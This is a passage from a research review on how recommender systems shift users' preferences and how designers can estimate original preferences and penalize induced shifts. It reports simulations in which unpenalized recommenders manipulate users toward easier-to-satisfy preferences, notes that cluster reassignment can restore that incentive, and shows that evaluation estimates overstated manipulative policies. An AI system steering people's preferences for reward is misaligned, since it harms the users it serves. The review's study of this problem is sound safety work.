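Although the independence assumption can remove an incentive to influence users further, it does not remove past influence from the training data, so the estimate of users' original preferences can still be wrong. If designers fit an independent model to the full log of the L and H users, the model has to summarize each group's rising click chances with one number, and the best-fitting numbers are 0.35 and 0.75. The comics experiment by Liu and colleagues also suggests that the assumption is false for real people, at least over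 short periods.

Stronger assumptions can replace the missing time order. Sinha and colleagues report recovering users' intrinsic preferences from a single snapshot of pooled ratings. They assume that the recommender works from similarities between items, that users accept its suggestions with a constant probability, and that its effects fade with each round of feedback. They also assume that each user's average rating is roughly the same in the true and the observed data. The average click rates of the L and H users rose, so these users would violate that last assumption unless their interest in other topics fell by a similar amount. Sinha and colleagues suggest that their assumptions fit a short time span, or a recommender whose effects are minor compared with users' own tastes, but a safety design has the least to correct in those cases.

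### How many clusters to use

A platform that groups its users by behaviour has to decide how many clusters to use. Using fewer clusters reduces noise but hides differences between people. With one cluster for all 200 users in the example, the pooled click rate is about 0.62, more than double the L users' original preference. Two clusters separate L from H. With a separate cluster for each user, no users' data are mixed, but an estimate for an L user rests on two reactions and has a standard error of about 0.34.

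*Offline Clustering of Linear Bandits* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off for a system that must learn from a fixed log. The algorithm estimates each user's tastes separately, then connects two users if their estimates differ by less than a chosen threshold minus a margin for the uncertainty in both estimates. Users with too little data stay unconnected. A larger threshold reduces noise by giving each user more neighbours, but it may bring in people with different tastes. If the threshold is no larger than the smallest gap between any two real groups, the error from mixing different people disappears but the error from noise grows.

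That analysis assumes each user's tastes never change. In the example, the gap between L and H is 0.3. An L user who has seen three posts is at distance 0 from a new H user and 0.3 from a new L user. Any threshold loose enough to connect the two L users also connects them to the H user. More data would not help, because it shrinks the margin for uncertainty and makes the algorithm more confident that the influenced L user belongs with H.

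Adding more clusters also does not remove the recommender's influence. Even if everyone in each cluster had the same original tastes, the pooled rates would still be too high by 0.05 and 0.15.

### When users change clusters

Most systems update their clusters as new clicks arrive, and this can hide the evidence of influence. Take a cluster of three L users with original preferences of 0.3 and a cluster of three H users with original preferences of 0.6. The recommender raises one L user's preference to 0.6, so the first cluster's average rises to 0.4. The system then moves this user to the second cluster, and the averages return to 0.3 and 0.6. An analyst who tracked only the averages would not see that one user's preference had doubled.

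Reassigning users to different clusters can also restore the incentive that the redesigned reward was meant to remove. Carey and colleagues warn that removing an incentive on one variable does little good in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Cluster membership can be such a proxy. Suppose the click model is frozen and predicts a click rate of 0.35 for L users and 0.75 for H users on the original topic, and 0.5 for both on an alternative. If the system still reassigns users according to their latest clicks, the recommender can increase its reward by getting an L user reclassified as H.

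If that takes three posts, the recommender loses 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 predicted clicks by not showing the alternative. After the user changes clusters, each further post on the original topic gets 0.25 more predicted clicks than the alternative would, so two such posts more than make up for the loss. To prevent this, designers would have to freeze each user's cluster as well as the click model, but then a user who was put in the wrong cluster at the start would stay there.

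One of the few large measurements of how often people change clusters comes from the shopping site Taobao. In *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2020) started with five months of records from 86,192 users. They compared "followers", who clicked on something in at least 80% of the pages of recommendations they saw, with "ignorers", who did so in at most 20%. The researchers represented each item as a list of numbers and measured a user's tastes at a given time by averaging the lists for the items in a block of 100 clicks. They then clustered the users' first blocks and, separately, their last blocks.

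The two clusterings had little in common. The researchers compared them with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and around 0 for agreement no better than chance. It averaged 0.099 for followers and 0.077 for ignorers, so being grouped together in the first block was a poor predictor of being grouped together in the last. Part of this instability may come from the method, because clustering algorithms can divide nearly the same data in quite different ways. The researchers did not report how well two clusterings from the same period would agree.

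Ge and colleagues concluded from the followers' higher score that recommendations had reinforced their interests. The items shown to followers also became about 0.6% less varied, while the variety of items shown to ignorers hardly changed. The two groups' cluster agreement was almost identical for purchases.

The conclusion about reinforcement is weaker than it looks because the researchers did not assign anyone to follow or ignore recommendations. People whose tastes were already steady may have ended up among the followers because they are easier to recommend to and so clicked on more recommendations.

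The number of clusters also affects this comparison. Using a statistical criterion that rewards good fit and penalizes extra clusters, the researchers chose 24 clusters for the followers' clicks and 20 for the ignorers'. The scores were almost flat near both maxima, so they also tried five more and five fewer clusters. In a second test, they kept the users' first cluster labels and measured how much worse those labels fitted the last block. The fit score fell by 48.2 points for followers and 50.7 for ignorers, which they took as further evidence that followers' interests were more stable. But those figures compare 24 clusters with 20. When both groups have 20 clusters, the study's results show a fall of 52.2 for followers and 50.7 for ignorers, so the order reverses. The Rand index result does not reverse in this way.

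The study can't show users' original preferences in any case. Ge and colleagues dropped the first two months of each user's records to give the recommender time to learn the user's tastes, so even the "first" block came after considerable exposure. They also trained the numerical representation of the items on all five months at once. This let them compare the first and last blocks on the same scale, but it also let clicks in May affect the measurement of a user's tastes in March.

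### Stable totals and changed individuals

Researchers who study opinions also use "cluster" for a group of people whose views have converged. These opinion clusters can form whether or not a recommender sorts its users, and they are easy to confuse with user clusters. With both kinds, an average or a distribution can stay the same while the people in it change.

Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, show how a recommender could produce this result. In their model, a user's next opinion is a weighted average of the original opinion, the current opinion and the latest recommendation:

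xₜ₊₁ = αx₀ + βxₜ + (1 − α − β)uₜ.

In the simplest case, the system picks one recommendation u at random for each user and keeps repeating it. The user's opinion then settles at

ηx₀ + (1 − η)u, where η = α/(1 − β).

η is the share of a user's final opinion that comes from their original one. Suppose original opinions and recommendations both follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. If η is 0, everyone ends up with the opinion the system recommended. The population's distribution is then the same as at the start, but the root-mean-square change in users' opinions is 1.41σ.

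Surveys have the same problem at intermediate values of η. If η is 0.9, users keep most of their original opinions and typically move by 0.14σ. If η is 0.1, they lose most of them and typically move by 1.27σ. In both cases the final distribution is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.91σ. Surveying the whole population before and after would therefore give the same results in both cases, even though individuals change nine times as much when η is 0.1.

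Lanzetti and colleagues also simulated recommenders that try something new at regular intervals and keep whatever gets the best response. When users' original opinions had little weight, the settings that changed individuals' opinions most tended to change the overall distribution of opinions least. This pattern faded as that weight increased. All users in the model were equally easy to influence, and the recommender did not use one user's reactions to decide what to show another, so the results show that the pattern can occur but give little indication of how often it does. Pagan and Lanzetti (2024) acknowledge in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, a later summary of the work, that scarce data make the findings hard to validate.

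The comics experiment is a small example with real people. For a series about office life, the order of presentation changed the average rating by only 0.05 points, because two larger effects nearly cancelled out. People who read comics every day rated the series 0.65 points lower in rotation than in one run, while less frequent readers rated it 0.55 points higher. Liu and colleagues had only about 40 people in each condition, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the same reversal appeared in all five series. A click model that pooled the two kinds of reader would not have detected these opposite effects.

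### Recommenders that see only groups

Privacy rules are pushing some companies toward pooled data even where they could keep individual histories. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback*, cite European and Californian privacy laws and Apple's requirement that apps ask permission to track people. They model a recommender that has data on how common each type of user is and what each type tends to like, but not on who the current user is. It must infer the user's type from likes during the session, and the user leaves after the first dislike.

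In the paper's example, two types of user are equally common. Type 1 users like category A with probability 0.95 and category B with probability 0.79. Type 2 users like A with probability 0.10 and B with probability 0.81. Across all users, 80% like the first post if it comes from B, compared with 52.5% for A, so B looks safer. But a system that always shows A collects more likes per user on average, 9.55 compared with 4.01 for one that always shows B. Most type 2 users leave at once when they see A, but type 1 users stay for about 19 likes.

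Under the better policy, 52.5% of users like the first post, and 87% of those who remain like the second. In pooled data, users would seem to be growing fonder of the topic, as they did in the example with the L and H users. Yet every user's preferences stay fixed in this model, and the share rises only because users who dislike A have left. Pagan and Lanzetti point out that a population's opinions cannot change if no individual's do, but this holds only while the population is made up of the same people. An analyst therefore has to follow the same users from one exposure to the next, as well as keep the exposures in order.

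When sessions are anonymous, the system can't follow a user from one visit to the next. If an L user sees three posts on Monday and returns on Friday with a 0.6 chance of clicking, the system treats them as a new user and records Friday's first post as their first contact. If L and H users are equally common and the system knows each type's original preferences, one like raises its estimate that this is an H user from 1/2 to 2/3. Keinan and Ben-Porat avoid the problem by assuming that types never change and the system already knows what each type likes. A real system would have to learn this from earlier logs, which its recommendations may already have affected.

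Some designers deliberately discard individual histories. Jha and Gummadilli (2026), in *Privacy Preserving Recommender Systems Balancing Personalization with Privacy*, built a test system on synthetic data for about 5,000 shoppers and 2,000 products. They grouped customers into cohorts of several hundred to avoid relying on detailed browsing histories and timestamps. Some cohorts were based on age or region, which recommendations cannot change, but others were based on behaviour, such as "bargain hunters" and "high-engagement clickers". The researchers also added random noise during training to limit what anyone could infer about a single customer from the finished model.

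One model that predicts purchases from the order of past actions reportedly learned better from cohorts because the sequences became smoother. Such smoothing can also erase the changes in an individual's behaviour that would reveal influence. A model that protects privacy by preventing outsiders from reconstructing a customer's history also prevents a safety engineer from working out what that customer originally liked. A cohort's average reaction to its first encounters with a type of content could still be measurable despite the noise, if the platform recorded which encounters came first. The platform might then learn what Boris's cohort originally thought of cycling videos, but not what Boris himself thought.

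## Learning how exposure changes preferences and simulating its absence

If the platform knew how cycling videos change people's preferences, it might be able to infer Boris's original preference for them, x₀, from his later clicks. It could then use x₀ to predict what he would have liked under a different recommender. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes using interaction logs to learn how preferences change.

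"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" argues that every recommender influences its users, so a company that chooses a recommender also chooses how to influence them. The paper argues that removing the incentive to manipulate users is not enough, because systems that never plan ahead can still push users in undesirable directions. It proposes that designers predict how a new recommender would change preferences before deploying it, compare the predicted changes with ones they trust, and train the recommender to stay close to those.

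### From recorded choices to a model of change

In the example of the L and H users, each post raised the chance of a click by δ. We can find δ from ordered click records, though not from the pooled click rate. If the same L users click at rates of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on successive posts, and only the posts are changing these users, δ is 0.1. Carroll and colleagues replace this single number with a neural network, because the effect of a post may depend on everything the user saw before it.

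The network reads a user's history, meaning the list of items on offer at each step and the item the user chose. It then outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preference. No log contains that preference, so the researchers can't check the output directly. Instead they assume a choice model, a formula for how likely a person with a given preference is to choose each item on a list:

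P(choosing item i) ∝ (share of the list that is like i) × exp(β × match between i and the preference)

People nearly always choose the best match when β is high, and ignore their preferences when β is zero. The formula turns the network's estimate of the preference into a prediction of the next choice, which the log does contain. Training adjusts the network until its predicted choices fit the recorded ones.

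The results depend heavily on the formula assumed to link users' preferences to their choices. Carroll and colleagues consider such an assumption almost necessary, but they acknowledge that even with it, different beliefs about a user's preference can predict exactly the same choices.

A policy that no one has deployed can be simulated by letting it produce a list, sampling the user's choice from the network's prediction, adding both to the history and repeating. Averaging many runs gives the expected preferences at each future step. The new policy will create histories unlike those in the log, so the method works best if the log comes from many different recommenders.

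### Working backward to x₀

A simulation that starts from today's user inherits whatever past recommenders have done to that user. A second network therefore estimates x₀. It sees a user's whole history except the first step and guesses the initial preference. The choice model converts the guess into a prediction of the hidden first choice, and training corrects the network when the prediction is wrong. Bayes' rule then brings the first choice back in:

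P(x₀ | all choices) ∝ P(first choice | x₀) × P(x₀ | later choices)

Suppose a user is equally likely to be an L user, whose probability of clicking on a post about the topic started at 0.3, or an H user, whose probability started at 0.6. Suppose also that each post raises this probability by 0.1, and that the user ignored the first post and clicked on the fourth. An L user clicks on the fourth post with probability 0.6 and an H user with probability 0.9, so based on that click alone, there is a 40% chance that this is an L user. L users ignore the first post more often (0.7 against 0.4), which raises the chance to 54%. An analyst who believed that posts don't change preferences would get 47% from the same two reactions, and would guess H instead of L.

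A third network takes the estimate of x₀ and predicts how the user's preferences would have developed under another policy. Since no log records the same user under two recommenders, this network learns by reconstructing what the user actually did, given the estimated x₀. This loses some information, because two people with the same initial preference may have had different expectations or habits, which the estimate of x₀ doesn't include.

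### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" in preferences that they are willing to trust and treat departures from them as suspect, rather than trying to say which changes are bad. One safe shift is no change from x₀. Another is the change a user would undergo with random recommendations, which they call the natural shift, though whether a random feed is natural is debatable. The list is incomplete, so the method will sometimes penalize harmless changes.

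They measure distance through the items a user chooses. Let iₜ be the item chosen at step t under the new policy, m(i, x) the match between an item and a preference, and rₜ the preference the user would have had under random recommendations. The distance from the natural shift is the sum over all steps of

m(iₜ, xₜ) − m(iₜ, rₜ),

or how much less the user would have valued the same items without the new policy's influence. The distance from x₀ has the same form. Training maximizes ordinary engagement minus the two weighted distances. With the weights used in the experiment, this amounts to maximizing

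m(iₜ, xₜ) + m(iₜ, x₀) + m(iₜ, rₜ).

The middle term resembles the reward for clicks predicted from original opinions, but it scores an item that the influenced user chose. Under the path criterion, the recommender can therefore still gain by controlling xₜ, for example by keeping it close to x₀. Carroll and colleagues say they do not want a system that keeps people's preferences static, and they describe combining the terms as hedging their bets.

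Kanwal and Tran replace the penalty with two firm limits, one on how much preferences shift in a single step and one on the cumulative shift, both relative to a baseline policy. When preferences can't be observed, they propose comparing what the person would choose in one fixed situation under each policy.

### A simulated audience on a circle

Researchers can't observe a real person's preferences to check an estimate, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They represented preferences and items as directions on a circle and measured the match between them by the cosine of the angle, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. All users' preferences started near 130°. The simulation made users choose more consistently when their preferences were near 80°, and much more consistently near 270°. Because consistent users are easier to satisfy, a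 recommender can gain by moving users' preferences to 270°.

The simulated users also tended, at each step, to adopt whatever preference they expected the feed to satisfy. They expected the next feed to resemble the most common items in the current one. Under random recommendations, most users' preferences drifted toward 80°.

The researchers generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and trained the networks on 7,500 of them. In half of the histories, the recommender picked at random among lists that each concentrated on one kind of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix 80% of the time. The baseline that the networks would have to simulate, a random recommender, also shows an even mix, so about 40% of the recorded lists matched it. A commercial log would contain far fewer such lists.

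On held-out histories, the estimates of users' next preferences and of x₀ were nearly as good as those of an oracle given the true rules of preference change. They stayed accurate when the assumed choice model was somewhat wrong, but got worse as its error increased. The estimates of what each user would have liked under random recommendations were less accurate.

The researchers then trained recommenders with and without the penalty, either on the true simulated users (oracle access) or on the learned imitation of them. If the recommender has moved a user from an original preference of 130° to 270° and the user chooses an item at 270°, the item's match is 1 with the current preference, −0.77 with the original preference and −0.98 with a natural preference of 80°, which adds up to −0.75. If the user had stayed at 130° and chosen an item there, the total would be 1 + 1 + 0.64 = 2.64.

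These are the summed scores for recommenders trained to plan ahead:

| Training | Penalty | Match with current preference | Match with x₀ | Match with natural preference | True total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True users | No | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| True users | Yes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Learned simulator | No | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
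| Learned simulator | Yes | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The true totals agree with the sums of their parts to within 0.03. Without the penalty, the recommender shifted users' preferences toward 270° and served them items that, on balance, they would not have valued under their original preferences. The penalty prevented most of this, and it worked almost as well when the recommender trained only on the learned simulator. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight. With oracle access, though, the match with current preferences fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% drop that a company would notice.

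Adding the penalty raised the short-sighted recommender's true total from 9.69 to 12.90. Without the penalty, it moved users in the same direction as the planning recommender, but less far, which supports the claim that a recommender can cause unwanted shifts without planning them.

### What the estimated scores missed

A real platform would have only the last column of the table. Under either kind of training, the estimates in that column correctly put the penalized recommender far ahead of the unpenalized one, so a designer using them to choose between the two would have chosen the better one.

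The estimates greatly overstated the performance of the unpenalized recommenders. For the one trained in the simulator, the estimated total was 7.17, more than double the true total of 3.36. Most of that error came from the match with users' natural preferences, which was estimated at +1.48 but was actually −1.83. The model predicted that users shown a random feed would have liked items that they would in fact have disliked. The same error appears for the recommender trained on true users, whose match was estimated at +2.05 but was actually −1.09. As a result, the estimates captured only about 60 to 65% of the penalty's benefit. Anyone who used them with a pass mark, such as a minimum total of 7, would have approved a policy that strongly manipulated its users.

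A likely reason is that the unpenalized recommenders produced user histories that were rare in the training data. If so, the estimates are least reliable for the policies that most need checking.

Carroll and colleagues report that the estimates preserve the ordering of the policies. The estimates do rank penalized and unpenalized recommenders correctly, but they reverse the order of the two penalized ones. The recommender trained on true users has the higher true score (16.05 against 15.52), while the one trained in the simulator has the higher estimated score (15.15 against 14.87). The gap is small, but its direction is worrying because the simulator-trained recommender was optimized against the same model that was then used to evaluate it.

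### Rules taken from psychology

A flexible network can also learn an implausible pattern of change when it has little data. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) propose starting from effects that psychologists have already measured. The simulated users in the circle experiment instead follow an economic theory in which people choose convenient preferences. Curmei and colleagues criticize this because Carroll and colleagues never discuss whether people using a recommender behave that way.

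The simplest of their rules covers mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them more often:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + γ(vₜ − xₜ)

Here vₜ is the item shown, and γ is the share of the gap between the user's preference and vₜ that one exposure closes. If a cycling video counts as 1 and γ is 0.1, Boris's preference goes from 0.2 to 0.28 after one video and passes 0.8 after fourteen. Hedonic adaptation, the tendency to return to a usual level of enjoyment, has the same form with a fixed personal baseline in place of vₜ, so it moves Boris's preference back toward that baseline whatever the system shows him. In operant conditioning, people's preferences move toward content that was better than they expected and away from content that was worse. Their expectations come from their own past ratings, with recent ones counting most.

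In simulations, ratings stayed fairly steady under the mere exposure rule but swung up and down under the operant conditioning rule, as users grew fond of an item, came to expect it, got bored and started again with something else. Curmei and colleagues found no record of such swings in the psychological literature, so either recommenders produce a new effect or the operant conditioning formula is wrong. Data from a working platform could help determine which.

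The reviewed experiments also found opposite effects of exposure. In one, people's ratings of product shapes rose by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale with each further exposure, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the shapes were. In another, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the tenth second and the end of the first minute, so no single value of γ fits both experiments.

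If the rule for how preferences change is known, it can in principle be run backward. Under mere exposure, xₜ = (xₜ₊₁ − γvₜ)/(1 − γ), so x₀ can be calculated from γ, the items shown and the current preference. But with γ at 0.1, each step back divides any error by 0.9. Over 50 exposures, an error of 0.01 in the estimate of the current preference grows to about 1.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. Curmei and colleagues assume the original preferences rather than calculating them. They draw initial preferences at random, fix the baseline in advance and leave estimation from data to future work.

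In one of their simulations, a recommender that showed only items in the direction the user had just moved beat a standard rule on both engagement and variety. This matters for how platforms judge recommenders, because the gains came from deliberately shifting users' preferences, and neither measure revealed a problem.

### Effects of single items in real logs

*A Causal View for Item-level Effect of Recommendation on User Preference* (Cai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) studies how much showing a user item v changes the chance that the user later clicks on item j. This question is narrower and can be partly answered with real data. The main dataset covers about 750,000 Microsoft News readers and 98 million exposures.

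They divide the log into short periods so that changes over time, such as declining interest in a story, don't distort the comparison. Within each period they compare readers who had already seen v with readers who had not, leaving out those who first saw it during the period. They pair each exposed reader with an unexposed one whose past click rates are similar, both overall and in v's category. They then use the unexposed reader's reaction to j to estimate how the exposed reader would have reacted without seeing v.

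Among pairs of articles with overlapping readerships, seeing v had a positive estimated effect on clicks for j in 57% of cases. The average effect was 0.75 percentage points, which is fairly large for a site where people click on about 4% of what they see. The average was 1.24 points when both articles belonged to the same category and 0.24 points, with a median of zero, when they did not. Cai and colleagues conclude that the site's recommendations "unavoidably lead to filter bubbles", in which the system keeps reinforcing what people already like. That conclusion is too strong, because the estimated effect was zero or negative in 43% of the pairs with overlapping readerships.

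The pairing was also imperfect, since overall click rates still differed significantly between exposed and unexposed readers in 19% of comparisons, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Past click rates may already reflect earlier recommendations.

The method estimates an average effect and does not infer or assume anyone's original preference. An "unexposed" reader has not seen one particular article but may have seen thousands of others.

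Since the 1980s, economists have worked on the related problem of whether a past choice causes the next one or both reflect a lasting taste. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, builds on models that allow for both and simulates what people would watch if the service removed a film or show. Such a model infers lasting tastes from viewing records, but those tastes may have formed after the recommendations began.

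Users' preferences can also seem to have changed when the platform has only learned more about them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports that a campaign had lasting effects because it revealed existing demand, but an analyst could mistake those effects for a change in preferences caused by the campaign.

### A fixed inherent profile

Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, give every user an inherent profile x₀ that never stops mattering:

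xₜ₊₁ = βx₀ + αvₜ + (1 − α − β)xₜ

This model is nearly the same as that of Lanzetti and colleagues, except that vₜ is the item the user chose, which the system may not have recommended. With the settings in their experiment, β = 0.15 and α = 0.5 for harmless content, the preference of someone who consumes only harmless content settles where x₀ has a weight of 0.15/0.65, or 23%.

In this model, the recommender never shows harmful items. Users who reject its suggestions choose from everything available, including the harmful items, and whatever they choose shifts their tastes. If tastes were fixed, recommending the items each user likes best would both maximize clicks and minimize harm. When tastes can change, that policy may draw users toward interests close to harmful content.

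Chee and colleagues tested this with film ratings from MovieLens, using 100 users and 100 films in each of five genres. They counted a film as harmful if the film database IMDb rated it "severe" in any category of its parental guide. The results for action films were as follows:

| Policy | Chance that the user accepts a recommendation | Chance that the user chooses a harmful film |
|---|---|---|
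| Plans for changing tastes | 81% | 5.5% |
| Serves x₀ only | 78% | 7.1% |
| Random | 49% | 16.2% |

The planning policy beat the one that serves x₀ on both measures in all five genres, which supports modelling change. Considering only original preferences removes a recommender's incentive to exploit people, but also any incentive to track where their tastes are heading. Random recommendations did worst because users rejected them and looked elsewhere, so the baseline that Carroll and colleagues treat as safe would be the most harmful of these policies. The planning policy does well by deliberately steering people's tastes away from harmful films, which requires someone to decide in advance which films are harmful.

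The researchers assumed each user's inherent profile, x₀. They ran matrix factorization on MovieLens ratings and used each user's resulting vector as x₀, although MovieLens is itself a recommender and may have shaped those ratings. They left open how to learn profiles that nobody can observe.

*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) also assumes that users have an innate opinion, and lets them protect it by changing how often they click. A user who always clicks drifts far from that opinion, while one who clicks less and less stays aligned with it but eventually stops clicking. A user can be better off tolerating some drift and clicking less in response to it than giving up clicking altogether.

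### Language models as simulated users

Several recent simulators use a language model to simulate the user. *SimUSER* (2025) gives the model a persona and a memory. *Mirroring Users* (2025) fine-tunes a model that reads a user's profile, history and current list of items, writes out its reasoning and picks one item. These simulators don't need to assume a formula for how preferences turn into choices, which is the assumption Carroll and colleagues' method depends on most.

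The simulator closest to that method is in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). A language model uses a customer's Amazon records to write a first-person description of the customer's interests, habits and reasons for buying. This base profile stays fixed as an anchor. A second profile starts as a copy, and the model revises it every five rounds based on what the simulated customer has chosen since. In each of 15 rounds, the customer picks one of five products and the recommender retrains on all customers' picks.

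With about 5,000 simulated buyers of office products, all four recommenders narrowed the range of products they showed. They differed more in how much different customers' lists overlapped. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the average overlap reached 0.22 under one conventional recommender and 0.06 under one that uses a language model to generate recommendations.

Here a model infers each customer's original preferences from past behaviour and writes them down as a base profile. But the records come from a store that has recommended products since the late 1990s, so the profile describes customers as they were when the simulation began, when those recommendations may already have influenced them. The overlap and variety scores measure what the recommenders showed, and give little information about how much anyone's tastes changed. To estimate an induced shift, the researchers would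 have to run the simulation again with the same customers and base profiles under a baseline policy, then compare the revised profiles at the end.

Such a comparison would be only as reliable as the simulated users' resemblance to real people. *SR-Agent* (2026) cites work by Yoon and colleagues showing that simulated users can deviate systematically from people. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) identifies one such deviation. Simulators usually describe a user's tastes separately from how active the user is, and the activity level should affect only how long the user browses. But it also changed what the simulated users preferred and distorted the satisfaction scores that researchers use to compare recommenders. Researchers could mistake a leak like this for the recommender's influence. If a run of engaging recommendations led the model to describe a user as more active,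 the user's simulated tastes might change even though the same recommendations would not have changed a real person's tastes.

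## Whether users have an original preference to find

The methods described so far assume that every user had an original preference. Carroll and colleagues list this among the limitations of their recommender work, which "assumes that there is such a thing as fixed preferences". If no such preference exists, better data will not help anyone find x₀.

### The sceptical case

People who open a new app have already spent years with other feeds, friends and the news. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomized study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarized. If Facebook can change attitudes, a news app that measures a new user's opinions on the first day is partly measuring Facebook's influence. The definition of x₀ does not exclude such influences, but it is unclear why a safety design should protect a preference that another company's recommender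 helped create.

Psychologists have raised a deeper doubt. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviewed evidence that people often construct a preference at the moment someone asks for it. In one experiment, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers two bets, using chips worth 25 cents each:

| Bet | Chance to win | Chance to lose |
|---|---|---|
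| Safer bet | 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips | 1/12 chance of losing 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips | 10/12 chance of losing 5 chips |

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when the researchers asked the gamblers for the lowest price they would accept for each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. Later experiments found that most of these reversals happened because people overpriced the long shot, probably because a question about money draws attention to the size of the prize. Slovic notes that this does not mean the choice is the "true" preference and the price is a biased report of it.

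A recommender's log has the same ambiguity. Users click by choosing from a list but give star ratings to one item at a time, so one film could get more clicks than another but lower ratings. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) suggests that using a recommender can itself construct preferences. *How actions create--not just reveal--preferences* (Ariely and Norton, 2008) adds that people mistake the effects of passing circumstances for stable tastes. A user who clicks on a post because it is at the top of the page may conclude that she likes its topic. Even the first click, c₀, would then help create the preference that an analyst infers from it.

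Economists who tried to eliminate the reversals found it surprisingly hard. The rate fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes instead of money. Experimenters eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, argues that people also have inherent preferences, which matter most when they experience the thing itself. A reply, *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), objects that "inherent" is unclear and that circumstances can shape the experience too. It also points out that a constructed preference can be stable.

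Someone who has watched hundreds of cycling videos knows much more about them than the gamblers knew about their bets. The sceptical argument is therefore strongest for topics that are new to the user. Kanwal and Tran's review of the psychology supports this, since making a choice changes people's preferences most often when those preferences were already weak or uncertain.

People's answers also vary when no recommender is involved. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison was hard. Some participants seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others seemed to vary at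 random. Two different answers from one person are not enough to tell whether that person changed their mind or was briefly inattentive.

### Three meanings of "original"

Part of the disagreement comes from using "original preference" for three different things: the user's state at first contact, the state the user would have reached by now under a baseline policy, and a stable disposition the user tends to return to.

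Suppose Dana joins a video platform in a week when she has a sore knee and doesn't want to think about running. Her chance of clicking on a running video is 0.2 that week, but it is usually about 0.4. Her knee then heals and she joins a running club. These changes would have raised her chance to 0.5 by today if the platform had recommended videos at random. Under the platform's actual recommender, it is 0.8.

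| Meaning of "original" | Dana's original preference | Difference from today's 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| State at first contact | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| State today under random recommendations | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Level to which she returns | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Depending on which difference is treated as the induced shift, the change attributed to the recommender would be 0.6, 0.3 or 0.4. The 0.6 includes the effects of the healed knee and the running club, and the 0.4 includes the effect of the club. Only the 0.3, which comes from the comparison with random recommendations, isolates the recommender's effect, and only relative to random recommendations.

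The choice also affects what a redesigned recommender would show Dana. If she has a steady 0.45 chance of clicking on a cookery video, a system that scores videos by either her state at first contact or her usual level shows her cookery videos. A system that uses her state under random recommendations shows her running videos.

The third meaning also allows a different conclusion about harm. If Dana would drift back to 0.4 after leaving the platform, the recommender has moved her temporarily but has not changed her disposition. If she would settle at 0.6, it may have changed her more permanently. Some of the models described earlier, including the one in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, rely on this pull back toward x₀.

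*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) tests whether people have settled dispositions, using data from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times, about two years apart. If people durably change their minds, their answers should be more alike two years apart than four years apart. If they vary around a settled disposition, the length of the gap should make no difference. Across 536 combinations of question and panel, the settled-disposition model fitted better in 71%, the durable-change model fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive.

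This is good evidence that many opinions have something like a stable baseline, at least over four years, but weaker evidence that tastes in videos do. Only three questions favoured lasting change in every panel, and all three were about what people do or own: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. Reading a newspaper is closer to what a recommender logs than most survey opinions are. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) also cites longer studies that found changes in attitudes and values after major life transitions. Dana's 0.4 might therefore change if she had a child, regardless of what the platform showed her.

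### Baselines that need no untouched preference

Safety designers can accept much of the sceptical case and still remove the incentive to change users. To do this, they don't need the redesigned reward's value for x₀ to be Dana's true or untouched preference. They could score every running video at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 or a number chosen at random. A bad number gives Dana worse recommendations, but it doesn't reward the system for changing her.

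The designers have to fix the number in advance, or calculate it from a default that the recommender cannot influence, as in the policy, state and fixed baselines of Farquhar and colleagues. If preferences depend on how someone asks, the designers also have to specify the question. For example, they could define x₀ as the chance of a click when the video appears in the third position on a standard page. That definition is somewhat arbitrary, but it gives the estimate a specific target.

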